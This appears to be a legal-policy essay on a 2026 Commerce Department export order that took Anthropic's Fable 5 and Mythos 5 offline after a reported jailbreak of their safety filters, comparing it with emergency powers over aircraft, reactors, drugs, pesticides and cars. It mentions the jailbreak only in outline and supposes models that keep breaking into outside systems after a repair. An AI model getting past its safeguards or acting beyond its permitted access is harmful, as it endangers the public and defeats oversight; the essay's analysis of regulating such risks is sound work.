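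The two accounts are compatible. The National Security Agency could have verified that the jailbreak worked, and Anthropic could still be right that it gave attackers nothing new. The government's better argument is that Fable 5 has the same hacking ability as Mythos 5 behind its filters, so a small gap found within two days of launch could suggest larger ones. Amazon's warning is also hard to dismiss as a competitor's complaint, because Amazon had invested in Anthropic. On the published evidence, though, officials had shown only that a safeguard was imperfect, which Anthropic already admitted, and not that the imperfection was dangerous.

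The jailbreak also does little to explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users were vetted and had few filters to bypass. Officials did not publicly give any other reason for concern about its foreign users.

### Two provisions and their limits

Most export controls start from a list that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes. Exporters need a license to send listed items to certain countries. Neither model was on the list. The Biden administration had written a rule covering the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

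Commerce therefore used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for named items or customers. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends these letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular buyers in China, does not publish them, and often follows them with a public rule. Such letters are usually sensible because they stop one suspicious shipment without alerting the buyer.

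The letter to Anthropic rested on two provisions, one of which is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress wanted Commerce to control new technologies that matter to national security before they were added to the ordinary control list. The text, which LegalFix reprints, allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". This describes an is-informed letter, so Commerce was right that Congress had approved the method.

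Section 4817(b)(1) applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires several departments to identify such technologies together, through a process that includes public comment. Anthropic had released these models three days earlier. Commerce could argue that an earlier identification of some broader kind of AI technology covered them, but it would need a published identification to point to. It could also argue that "interim" means before the process is finished, but the statute limits interim controls to technology already identified.

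The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds countries in two embargo groups, such as Iran and North Korea. A qualifying end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard. A qualifying end use involves military items, such as developing or maintaining them. Stealing data from a hospital would not qualify, even if a Chinese spy did it, unless the spy belonged to military intelligence.

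Commerce applied this provision to every foreign national. The best justification is that Anthropic could not tell which of its foreign users worked for Russian or Chinese military intelligence, so the only safe course was to require a license for all of them. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds a factual basis in the public record for the risk, given the models' reported hacking ability, but calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented. But no website can be sure that a military spy is not among its users, so by the same reasoning Commerce could restrict almost any useful online service worldwide by naming six countries.

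A license would also have been hard to get, because under section 744.22(e) BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for a shipment to Russian military intelligence but is odd for a Canadian software developer.

### Whether using a model is an export

Both provisions cover only exports and similar transfers. Federal law defines an export as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it (a "deemed export"). Commerce therefore had to argue that a customer who asks the model a question and gets an answer has received the model itself, or some controlled technology, from Anthropic.

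The model's weights fit this scheme most easily, since giving a foreign engineer a copy is probably a release of technology. But customers never receive the weights, so a control limited to weights would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff, including, as Rozenshtein observes, some of the researchers best placed to fix the jailbreak.

BIS had addressed remote use of software several times. In a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, the bureau told a company that selling computing capacity over the internet is a service outside the export rules, because the provider sends the user no software or technology, and that a provider need not ask its customers' nationality (BIS 2009). This partly explains why Anthropic had no nationality checks ready in June. A 2011 opinion extended the 2009 reasoning to deemed exports (DeButts 2014). BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts*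 (2014) concludes that foreigners who use a program on an American server, without downloading it, have not received an export of software. All three opinions were still on the bureau's website in June.

Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. It is some evidence that BIS lacked the power, but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes bills to settle a doubt and courts give little weight to bills that have not become law.

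One possible reply from Commerce is that access gradually hands over the model itself through distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a massive number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to make this argument but finds it weak, because the export rules do not treat a finished program as released source code merely because an expert could laboriously reconstruct the code from it.

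The stronger argument, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use something the export rules cover, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The 2009 and 2014 opinions do not rule this out. The cloud provider in 2009 rented out computing power and could not see what its customers ran on it, whereas Anthropic's model composes the answer. The 2014 opinion also says that an export of technology may occur in such a setting even though no software is exported. If Fable 5 sent a foreign user working instructions for an attack tool, Commerce would have a respectable case that Anthropic had exported them.

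That case would support a narrow order, perhaps one requiring Anthropic to block certain kinds of answers to foreign users. Lutnick's letter instead applied the license requirement to the models themselves, and he did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. A court that reached the merits would probably have found the order broader than the law allows, but this is uncertain because judges are cautious when the government cites national security and the technology is new.

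### Negotiating the models back

Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked daily. Anthropic trained a new filter aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. It says the filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also reports that researchers from Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that account is accurate, the department's technical experts thought highly of the old safeguards, whose weakness had prompted the order.

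On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He lifted the license requirement for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also cited a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating.

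A third letter, on 30 June, ended the license requirement for both models after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) summarizes the letter's terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

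Some of these promises have no clear connection to Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic says part of its cooperation continues almost two years of work with the government, so it may have given up less than the letter suggests. Even so, an order about one flaw in one model led to the government having a say over future models, a role no statute had given Commerce.

OpenAI accepted limits without being ordered to. On the day of the second letter, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. The company said it had shown officials what the models could do and was starting with a small group at the government's request. It called this a short-term step toward wider release within weeks. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for such cooperation, but a company will find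 a request harder to refuse while its main competitor's best public model is offline by government order.

Informal requests like this one may affect more releases than formal orders do. They are quick, they allow a compromise that suits both sides, and a company that is unsure of its own model may welcome them. But they come with no finding, no expiry date and no decision that a customer or competitor can challenge. A statute could require officials to put any request to delay or limit a release in writing and report it to Congress, though it cannot prevent them from asking.

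### Congress and the courts

Members of Congress objected mainly to how little they knew. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and whether Commerce had followed the interagency process in section 4817. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order. Other questions covered what would have to happen for the restriction to end, and who would decide. They did not oppose restricting dangerous models. Five weeks later two of the signers, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced the rival House bills that would create a power to restrict them.

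The administration did little to dispel the suspicion that it had a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as vindication. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking ability. This doesn't prove a bad motive, since Amazon's report concerned Fable 5 and no other company's model. But Commerce had published no reasons for the order, so it had nothing to rebut the suspicion with.

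The only known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a startup that makes software for litigators. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, after its developers in Canada lost access to a model that Legion was building into its products. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's further argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which the main sanctions statute protects. The breadth of these claims reflects the limits on any challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency,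 so a plaintiff has to show that the department went beyond its statute or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that or on whether using a model is an export. Commerce can therefore send the same letter to another developer. Its legality would be just as doubtful, and the dispute would be just as likely to end before a court decided it.

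### Lessons for a drafter

A drafter should want to keep the speed of the June order. Commerce acted about a day after it heard of the problem, addressed the order to one company, and could undo it with a letter. Most of the order's other features are worth avoiding.

Export law controls foreign access, not danger in general. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order in full and left the jailbreak available to American criminals. The order protected the domestic public only because the company could not separate foreign users from Americans. Export law would also be poorly suited to loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behavior rather than from its users. In the hospital case, for example, there may never have been an export. A power meant for those cases has to depend on what the model can do or is doing, with users'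 nationality relevant only when foreign access is the danger.

Keeping the order secret made little sense, because customers noticed at once that the models were gone. Secrecy is better suited to a letter about a chip shipment, which the buyer should not find out about. The public learned of the order from Anthropic, and could read it only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Meanwhile, other developers could not tell whether their own models were at risk. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could have identified the technical features that worried it and published a control in a temporary category that the export rules keep for newly controlled items. Officials could also have published the order's scope, legal basis and duration while keeping the details of the jailbreak secret.

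Lutnick gave no condition for lifting the order. Anthropic had to work out from negotiations what would satisfy him, and what he eventually accepted went well beyond a fix for the original flaw. Commerce could have committed in writing to lift the restriction once its own testers confirmed that Fable 5 blocked the reported technique. That condition was workable, since Anthropic built a filter to block the technique within the 18 days. A written condition would have shown the company what to work on and made it harder for officials to add unrelated demands.

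Anthropic also did not get a hearing before or after the order took effect. The Export Control Reform Act guarantees a formal hearing before Commerce can impose a civil fine, but not over the license requirement itself. To get that hearing, Anthropic would have had to disobey the order and wait for Commerce to seek a fine, at the risk of being prosecuted first. The meeting on 15 June was the closest equivalent to a later hearing. It took place quickly and included engineers who understood the evidence, but nobody independent was there to decide whether the order should stand.

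## Precedents from aviation, nuclear power, medicines, pesticides and products

An airline or pilot who loses a license under an emergency order can get a ruling from outside the agency within about a week. Anthropic never got such a ruling in June. American regulators have had emergency powers over aircraft, reactors, drugs and pesticides for decades. They use some regularly and have used others once or hardly at all.

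### Aviation

Under 49 U.S.C. § 46105, the Administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an emergency order when the Administrator "is of the opinion" that an emergency exists in air safety and requires immediate action. The Administrator does not have to give notice, hold a hearing first or follow the usual procedures for federal agencies. The Administrator must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency but has no deadline for finishing it. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

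The FAA can also act through its licenses, which it calls certificates. It certifies aircraft designs, individual aircraft, airlines, mechanics and pilots, and it can suspend a certificate when safety and the public interest require it. Under *49 USC 44709*, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that also investigates accidents. An appeal normally puts the suspension on hold until the board rules. But if the FAA declares an emergency, the suspension takes effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the board to review the emergency declaration, and the board has five days to answer. The board must decide the appeal itself within 60 days.

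A law judge decides the 48-hour petition from written filings, because the Code of Federal Regulations rules out a hearing at that stage. Congress created this review in April 2000. Before then, according to NTSB's *Practice and procedures*, no administrative body could question the FAA's claim that an emergency existed. The review covers only certificate orders. When the FAA uses its general emergency power instead, the company has to challenge the order in an appeals court, which has no five-day deadline.

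The FAA used both powers against the DC-10 in 1979. On 25 May an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 during takeoff from Chicago, and all 271 people on board died. The orders reprinted by NTSB (1979) show that the FAA required inspections on 28 May and extended them on 29 May and 4 June, as mechanics kept finding cracks in the pylons that hold the engines to the wings. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* describes these as half steps by a tentative Administrator, Langhorne Bond. A passengers' association sued to force a full grounding. One federal judge deferred to the FAA, but another, Aubrey Robinson, ruled for the passengers.

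On 6 June, hours after the FAA confirmed cracks that the first inspections had missed, Bond suspended the type certificate, which is the approval of the aircraft's design. This grounded 138 aircraft at eight American airlines for 37 days, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40 year old lessons for Boeing*. Bond wrote that the DC-10 "may not" meet the certification standards. He did not have to find that it was unsafe, because the manufacturer held the certificate only on condition that the design met those standards.

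Airlines appealed to the safety board. Bloxham (1979), in *Blow to DC10 hopes*, reported that the board's law judge, William Fowler, ruled in July that he would lift the suspension in 48 hours unless the FAA appealed to the full board. The FAA's lawyer promised an appeal and added that the planes would stay on the ground anyway, under a separate order banning DC-10s from taking off or landing in the United States. This should worry anyone who drafts a review procedure, because the agency had lost before an independent judge and could still keep the planes grounded under an order outside his control. The FAA itself lifted the ban on 13 July, on condition that airlines inspected the pylons before further flight and at fixed intervals afterwards.

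Foreign airlines challenged the ban on landing and taking off, since their own governments had already declared their DC-10s safe. The U.S. government argued that the case was moot because the ban had ended after five weeks. Judge Robb (1981), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *British Caledonian Airways Limited, Petitioner, v. Langhorne Bond*, rejected that argument because an order so short would otherwise always escape review and the FAA might well issue another. He then set the ban aside. A treaty required the United States to accept foreign safety certificates unless the issuing country had fallen below international minimum standards. Bond might have been right about the danger, but he had never found that any country had fallen below those standards.

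The FAA acted on less evidence in 2019, but still late. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. A directive from Europe's regulator, EASA (2019), suspended flights from 19:00 UTC on 12 March. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reports that dozens of countries had grounded the plane while the FAA was still vouching for it. The FAA ordered its own grounding on 13 March. In FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the acting Administrator explained that new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking showed similarities between the crashes, which raised "the possibility of a shared cause", though he did not claim to know the cause.

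In December 2018, after the first crash, an internal FAA analysis projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the flaw. A House committee published the analysis a year later. The agency relied on a warning to pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The FAA moved faster in January 2024, grounding 171 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9, though nobody had died.

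The details of the 2019 order make it a good model. Planes already in the air could fly on to their next planned landing, and operators could get permits to fly without passengers for testing, repair or storage. Airlines that disobeyed risked losing their certificates. The FAA promised to lift the order once the emergency had passed, and it did so on 18 November 2020, after a 20-month review. FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains that an ordinary safety rule, which had been open to public comment, then took over for the existing American fleet and required repairs before any plane flew again.

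### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the country. *§ 2.202 Orders*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the commission modify, suspend or revoke a license for a violation or, even without one, for "potentially hazardous conditions." The order can take effect immediately if the commission finds that public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or that a violation was willful. The company has 20 days to answer under oath and can demand a later hearing.

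The company can also ask the presiding officer to set aside the order's immediate effect, on the ground that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff must reply within five days. The company has to present evidence, but the staff must persuade the officer that "adequate evidence" supports both the order and its immediate effect. The commission has described adequate evidence as trustworthy facts that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe the charges. This standard is close to the probable cause police need for an arrest, and well short of proof.

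The reactor remains shut throughout this process. The presiding officer cannot stay the order while considering the motion and has no fixed deadline for deciding it. Even a ruling for the company has no effect until the commissioners have reviewed it. This procedure is much harsher than the one in aviation, and every reviewer belongs to the agency that issued the order. It suits a hazard where one wrong restart could contaminate a region. A drafter who applied it to chatbots would need to show that a chatbot could cause harm on a similar scale.

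The commission used this power against the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that its regional office heard on 24 March that operators were sleeping in the control room. An investigator interviewed witnesses through the weekend, and on 31 March the commission ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. The other was already shut down for refueling.

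Stello based his order on the company's conduct; nothing had gone wrong with the reactor. In the order, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* quotes, he wrote that management "knew or should have known" that its staff would not follow the rules, and that the NRC therefore lacked "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. The company's record supported him. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, an audit by Congress's watchdog, counted eight notices of violation and $485,000 in penalties at Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987.

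The shutdown lasted two years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, 33 operators had slept on the job or neglected their duties, and the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant reopen. The company also faced a $1.25 million fine, a record at the time. The auditors found that the NRC had no criteria for what it or a utility should do after a shutdown, although it approved a recovery plan, carried out several inspections and held public meetings. Anthropic's 18 days of negotiation with the Commerce Department also lacked such criteria.

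The NRC has also shut down reactors because of an error in a calculation. In March 1979 it gave the owners of five reactors 48 hours to close them, after it learned that a computer program had understated the stress an earthquake would put on their pipes. No pipe had failed, but the companies had obtained their licenses partly on the basis of those calculations, so the error alone justified the order.

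### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally offer a drug's maker a hearing before withdrawing approval. Under 21 U.S.C. 355(e), however, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The maker then gets an expedited hearing. Congress barred the Secretary from delegating this power, even to the head of the FDA.

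A Secretary has used this emergency power once, against the diabetes drug phenformin. The drug sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the patients who developed it. An FDA advisory committee recommended in October 1976 that the drug come off the market. The following April a consumer group asked Joseph Califano, who headed what was then the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, to use the power. He agreed on 25 July 1977, but delayed the suspension for 90 days so that doctors could move patients to other treatments. A federal judge refused to block the order, and the FDA formally withdrew approval of the drug in November 1978.

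Califano had only rough estimates of the deaths, ranging from about 50 to 700 a year. He weighed how severe and how likely the harm would be while the ordinary process ran, what stopping the drug would do to patients already taking it, whether the FDA would probably withdraw the drug in the end, and whether a milder measure would work. Even the lowest estimate justified action, because diabetics had safer alternatives. An official deciding whether to switch off an AI system that a hospital depends on would have to weigh nearly the same factors.

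The FDA has managed without this power mainly because drug makers usually withdraw a drug when asked. They fear lawsuits from patients, and doctors stop prescribing a drug the FDA has publicly condemned. In April 2020, for example, the agency asked every maker of the heartburn drug ranitidine to withdraw it at once, and they did. A company that refuses can keep its drug on the market for years. In October 2020, the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, because a trial had found no benefit. Its maker contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Makena was a weak candidate for an emergency order, though, because the main complaint was that it did not work.

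### Pesticides

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers pesticides before anyone can sell them. Under 7 U.S.C. 136d(c), it can suspend a registration to prevent an imminent hazard during the months or years that a full cancellation takes. The company can normally demand an expedited hearing before the suspension starts. If the EPA finds that the emergency leaves no time for one, it can suspend first and hold the hearing later. It must then issue a notice of intent to cancel within 90 days, or the emergency order expires. The company can also ask a federal district court to stay the order.

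On 6 August 2024 the EPA issued its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years, against DCPA, a weedkiller that farmers used on broccoli, onions and cabbage. Studies had shown that DCPA could disrupt thyroid hormones in unborn babies, and the agency linked such changes to low birth weight and impaired brain development. The EPA's 2023 assessment had found that pregnant women handling the product could receive 4 to 20 times the exposure the agency considered safe for the fetus. The maker, AMVAC, gave up the product within weeks, and the EPA completed the cancellation in October.

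The emergency order followed years of delay. The EPA asked AMVAC for safety studies in 2013 and set a January 2016 deadline for the most important one, a thyroid study. AMVAC delivered it in August 2022, after the agency had threatened to suspend the product for missing data. The licensing system gave the EPA the right to demand evidence, but for years the agency did little when AMVAC failed to provide it. A law that lets an agency require tests of an AI model should specify what happens to the model if the company misses the deadline.

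### Products, workplaces and mines

The Consumer Product Safety Commission cannot stop the sale of a dangerous product by its own immediate order. Under 15 U.S.C. 2061, it can ask a federal judge to declare a product "imminently hazardous" and to order a recall, a refund or a public warning. It can also order a recall itself, but only after a hearing that may take years. In December 1987, after hundreds of deaths, the government sued five distributors of all-terrain vehicles under section 2061. It settled the same day, and the distributors agreed to stop selling the three-wheeled models.

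The commission more often uses publicity. On 17 April 2021 it warned parents to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, which had pulled children underneath it and killed one. Peloton called the warning inaccurate, then recalled about 125,000 machines on 5 May. The commission got the recall in 18 days without a court order, although a company with less to lose from bad publicity could have refused.

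The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also needs a court order to stop dangerous work. If an inspector finds a danger that could kill someone before normal enforcement would remove it, the inspector can warn the workers and the employer and recommend a lawsuit. Under 29 U.S.C. 662, a judge can then order the employer to fix the problem or remove the workers. An order issued without notice to the employer lasts no more than five days. Most employers deal with the danger while the inspector is still there, so OSHA seldom needs to go to court.

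Under 30 U.S.C. 817, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine must immediately order everyone out of the affected area. The operator can challenge the order later before an independent commission. Inspectors know the mines because they must examine each underground mine completely at least four times a year. They also see the danger themselves, and a mistaken order that clears one tunnel for an afternoon does little harm. Mine inspectors use this power routinely, unlike the Secretary's power over drugs.

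### Cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has no general power to order a car model off the road immediately. Before ordering a recall under 49 U.S.C. 30118, it must investigate, give the maker a chance to respond and make a final decision that the cars have a safety defect. The maker can contest the recall in court. As a result, nearly all recalls are voluntary, and a maker that refuses can cause long delays. In April 2023 the agency asked ARC Automotive to recall tens of millions of airbag inflators, some of which had exploded and killed people. ARC refused, and the agency had still not made a final decision at the end of 2024.

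California can act faster against driverless cars because companies need a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to run them. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect, having concluded that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide two days later, and its federal recall came only in November.

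The action against Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was narrower, and its cars still carry passengers on city streets. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The department will look for evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

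After similar incidents in the spring, Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, issued a federal recall of its fleet in June and updated the software. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the cars returned to freeways in July, and by November they were entering construction zones again. A recall depends on the maker's repair working, whereas a permit lets the regulator keep the cars off the road until someone has tested the repair.

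California also acted against a company with a good overall safety record. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company also says the construction-zone incidents on 5 November caused no injuries. But a low average crash rate is weak evidence about the risk from a repeated failure in one setting, particularly one where road crews work close to traffic. The department did not restrict the safer part of the service.

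### The regimes side by side

| Regime and law | Who decides | Trigger | When the order binds | Review | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, general emergency power (49 U.S.C. 46105(c)) | FAA Administrator | Opinion that an emergency needs immediate action | At once | Appeals court; 60 days to file | 737 MAX: 3 days after second crash, lasted 20 months |
| Aviation, certificates (49 U.S.C. 44709) | FAA Administrator | Safety and the public interest, plus an emergency | At once | NTSB; 5 days on the emergency, 60 on the appeal | DC-10: 12 days after crash, lasted 37 days |
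| Nuclear power (10 CFR 2.202) | NRC | Public health, safety or interest, or a willful violation | At once | Within the NRC; "adequate evidence" | Peach Bottom: 7 days after tip, lasted 2 years |
| Medicines (21 U.S.C. 355(e)) | Secretary in person | Imminent hazard to public health | At once, unless the Secretary sets a later date | Expedited later hearing | Phenformin: the only use |
| Pesticides (7 U.S.C. 136d(c)) | EPA | Imminent hazard and no time for a hearing | At once | Expedited later hearing; district court | DCPA: first in almost 40 years |
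| Consumer products (15 U.S.C. 2061) | Federal judge | Imminent and unreasonable risk of death or severe injury | When the judge orders | Ordinary appeal | All-terrain vehicles: settled in 1987 |
| Workplaces (29 U.S.C. 662) | Federal judge | Danger of death or serious harm before normal enforcement can work | When the judge orders | Ordinary appeal | Employers usually fix the danger first |
| Mines (30 U.S.C. 817) | Inspector | Imminent danger | At once | Independent commission | Routine use |
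| Cars, federal (49 U.S.C. 30118) | Highway safety agency | Safety defect | After the maker responds | District court | ARC inflators: no final decision by end of 2024 |
| Driverless cars, California permits | State motor vehicle department | Danger to the public | At once | Later hearing | Cruise: 22 days after crash; Waymo: 5 days after latest incident |

### Why officials use some powers and leave others idle

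The rank of the deciding official partly explains this pattern. A mine inspector can clear a tunnel within hours, but a cabinet Secretary deciding whether to suspend a drug has to master a technical file, publicly endorse or overrule the FDA, and answer personally for the result. Congress presumably reserved this power for the Secretary because suspending a drug is so serious, and as a result hardly anyone considers using it. Rank can't be the only cause, because the EPA went decades without using its emergency power even though no such rule applied to it.

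Some powers have an effect as threats even when they go unused. A drug maker may comply with an FDA request partly because it knows the Secretary could suspend the drug. Nobody can measure how often this happens. A better test is how long officials tolerate a known danger. Ranitidine makers withdrew the drug when asked, so the FDA did not need its emergency power. The EPA spent eleven years on DCPA, which suggests that its threat had little effect until the agency was ready to act on it.

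Licensing in advance makes an emergency order much easier to justify. The license sets the standard, the application gives the regulator a file of test results, and doubt about whether the company meets the standard can be enough to suspend. Bond in 1979 and Stello in 1987 both relied on such doubt. A consumer product regulator has no license or application file to rely on and has to prove the danger itself. But licensing also delays safe products, and it can make the regulator defensive. The FAA had approved the 737 MAX's design, so grounding the plane meant admitting that its approval might have been wrong.

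On-site inspectors help less than the mine example suggests. The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, yet according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, the sleeping at Peach Bottom had gone on for at least five months when a tip exposed it. The inspectors were useful after the tip, because the NRC had people who could quickly check the allegation and understood what it meant for safety. A regulator therefore needs protected informants as well as inspectors.

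Independent review is the safeguard companies most want, but agencies tend to fear that it will slow them down. The five-day review that Congress added in 2000 has not stopped the FAA from issuing emergency certificate orders. Review may even help agencies act sooner, because officials have less reason to wait for certainty if they know a mistake will be corrected within days, though the evidence for this is thin. In March 2019, the FAA acted after Europe did, even though no outside reviewer was holding it back.

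The consequences of a mistaken order have probably mattered more. Grounding the DC-10 disrupted eight airlines for over a month, and airlines can calculate such losses precisely. If the FAA had grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, 157 people would have lived, but nobody could have proved that the order saved them, and the agency would have faced complaints that it was unnecessary. Officials therefore have a reason to wait for a second disaster. Narrow orders reduce this pressure. California could act on Waymo within days partly because it was barring the cars from freeways rather than shutting down the company.

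### How far the comparison with AI holds

A hosted AI model is like an aircraft type in that every customer uses the same design. A flaw that one person finds is therefore present everywhere, and one order against the model deals with every instance at once. The developer can also comply faster than an airline, because it controls the servers. Anthropic trained a new filter in June, much as Waymo updated its software to return its cars to the freeway in July. Both companies could apply the fix everywhere remotely, but Waymo's repair shows why someone should test a fix before the regulator relies on it.

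The comparison fails once copies of a model's weights leave the developer's control. The FAA could ground American DC-10s because it knew who owned every one, and each was too large to hide. Copies of weights are easy to hide and cost almost nothing to make. Pesticides are the closest precedent, since farmers may have the weedkiller DCPA in their barns when the EPA suspends it, but those stocks eventually run out, unlike a file. An order covering copies of weights would have to reach the companies that host them, and would probably miss many copies.

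AI developers also hold no federal license that the government could suspend. Commerce had never approved Fable 5, so it had no certified standard to hold the model to and no required test results to re-examine. The NRC could close five reactors over a faulty calculation because their owners had promised that the calculation was right. An official who found a similar error in a developer's safety tests would have to show that the model itself was dangerous, which is much harder to do in a week. Licensing every frontier model before release would solve this, but companies update their models every few months, and a drug or reactor review takes years. Requiring developers to register their models and file test results would give the government some of the same evidence without making anyone wait for approval.

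Evidence about AI is weakest on failure rates. Airlines count flights and crashes, and Califano could at least estimate a range for deaths from phenformin. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a given kind of jailbreak leads to a successful attack, and a figure from last year's model may not apply to this year's. A model's behavior also depends on its instructions, its tools and the skill of the person trying to misuse it. An estimate as precise as the FAA's 15 crashes is not yet possible for AI, and the FAA did not ground the plane even with that estimate.

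Two of the older cases suggest what evidence officials could use instead. California restricted Waymo, without needing crash statistics, because Waymo's cars repeated a specific dangerous act after the company had tried to fix it. The NRC closed Peach Bottom because the company had lost control of its own staff. An AI regulator could look for similar failures, such as a model that keeps breaking into outside systems after a repair, or a developer that takes more than a week to notice what its agents are doing. Each is easier to establish than a probability of catastrophe. The NRC could rely on its licensees' duty to keep their plants under control as a condition of operating, but no federal law yet puts that duty on AI developers.

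## Precedents from pipelines, the power grid, banks and markets

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast, shut down its pipeline after criminals encrypted files on its business network and demanded a ransom. The company feared they would reach the computers that control the pipeline. The five-day stoppage emptied thousands of gas stations across the Southeast. Officials who can halt a pipeline, a power plant or a bank have to plan for that kind of harm, as would officials who could halt an AI model that hospitals or utilities rely on. Congress has mostly responded by limiting how long emergency orders last, but agencies have found ways to extend them.

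### Pipelines and railroads

Federal cybersecurity standards for pipelines were voluntary until the Colonial attack. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. Three weeks after the attack, it ordered operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. A second directive, in July 2021, required specific defenses. Operators complained that some of these did not suit the equipment that runs pipelines, and a year later the TSA rewrote the directive to set goals and let each company choose how to meet them.

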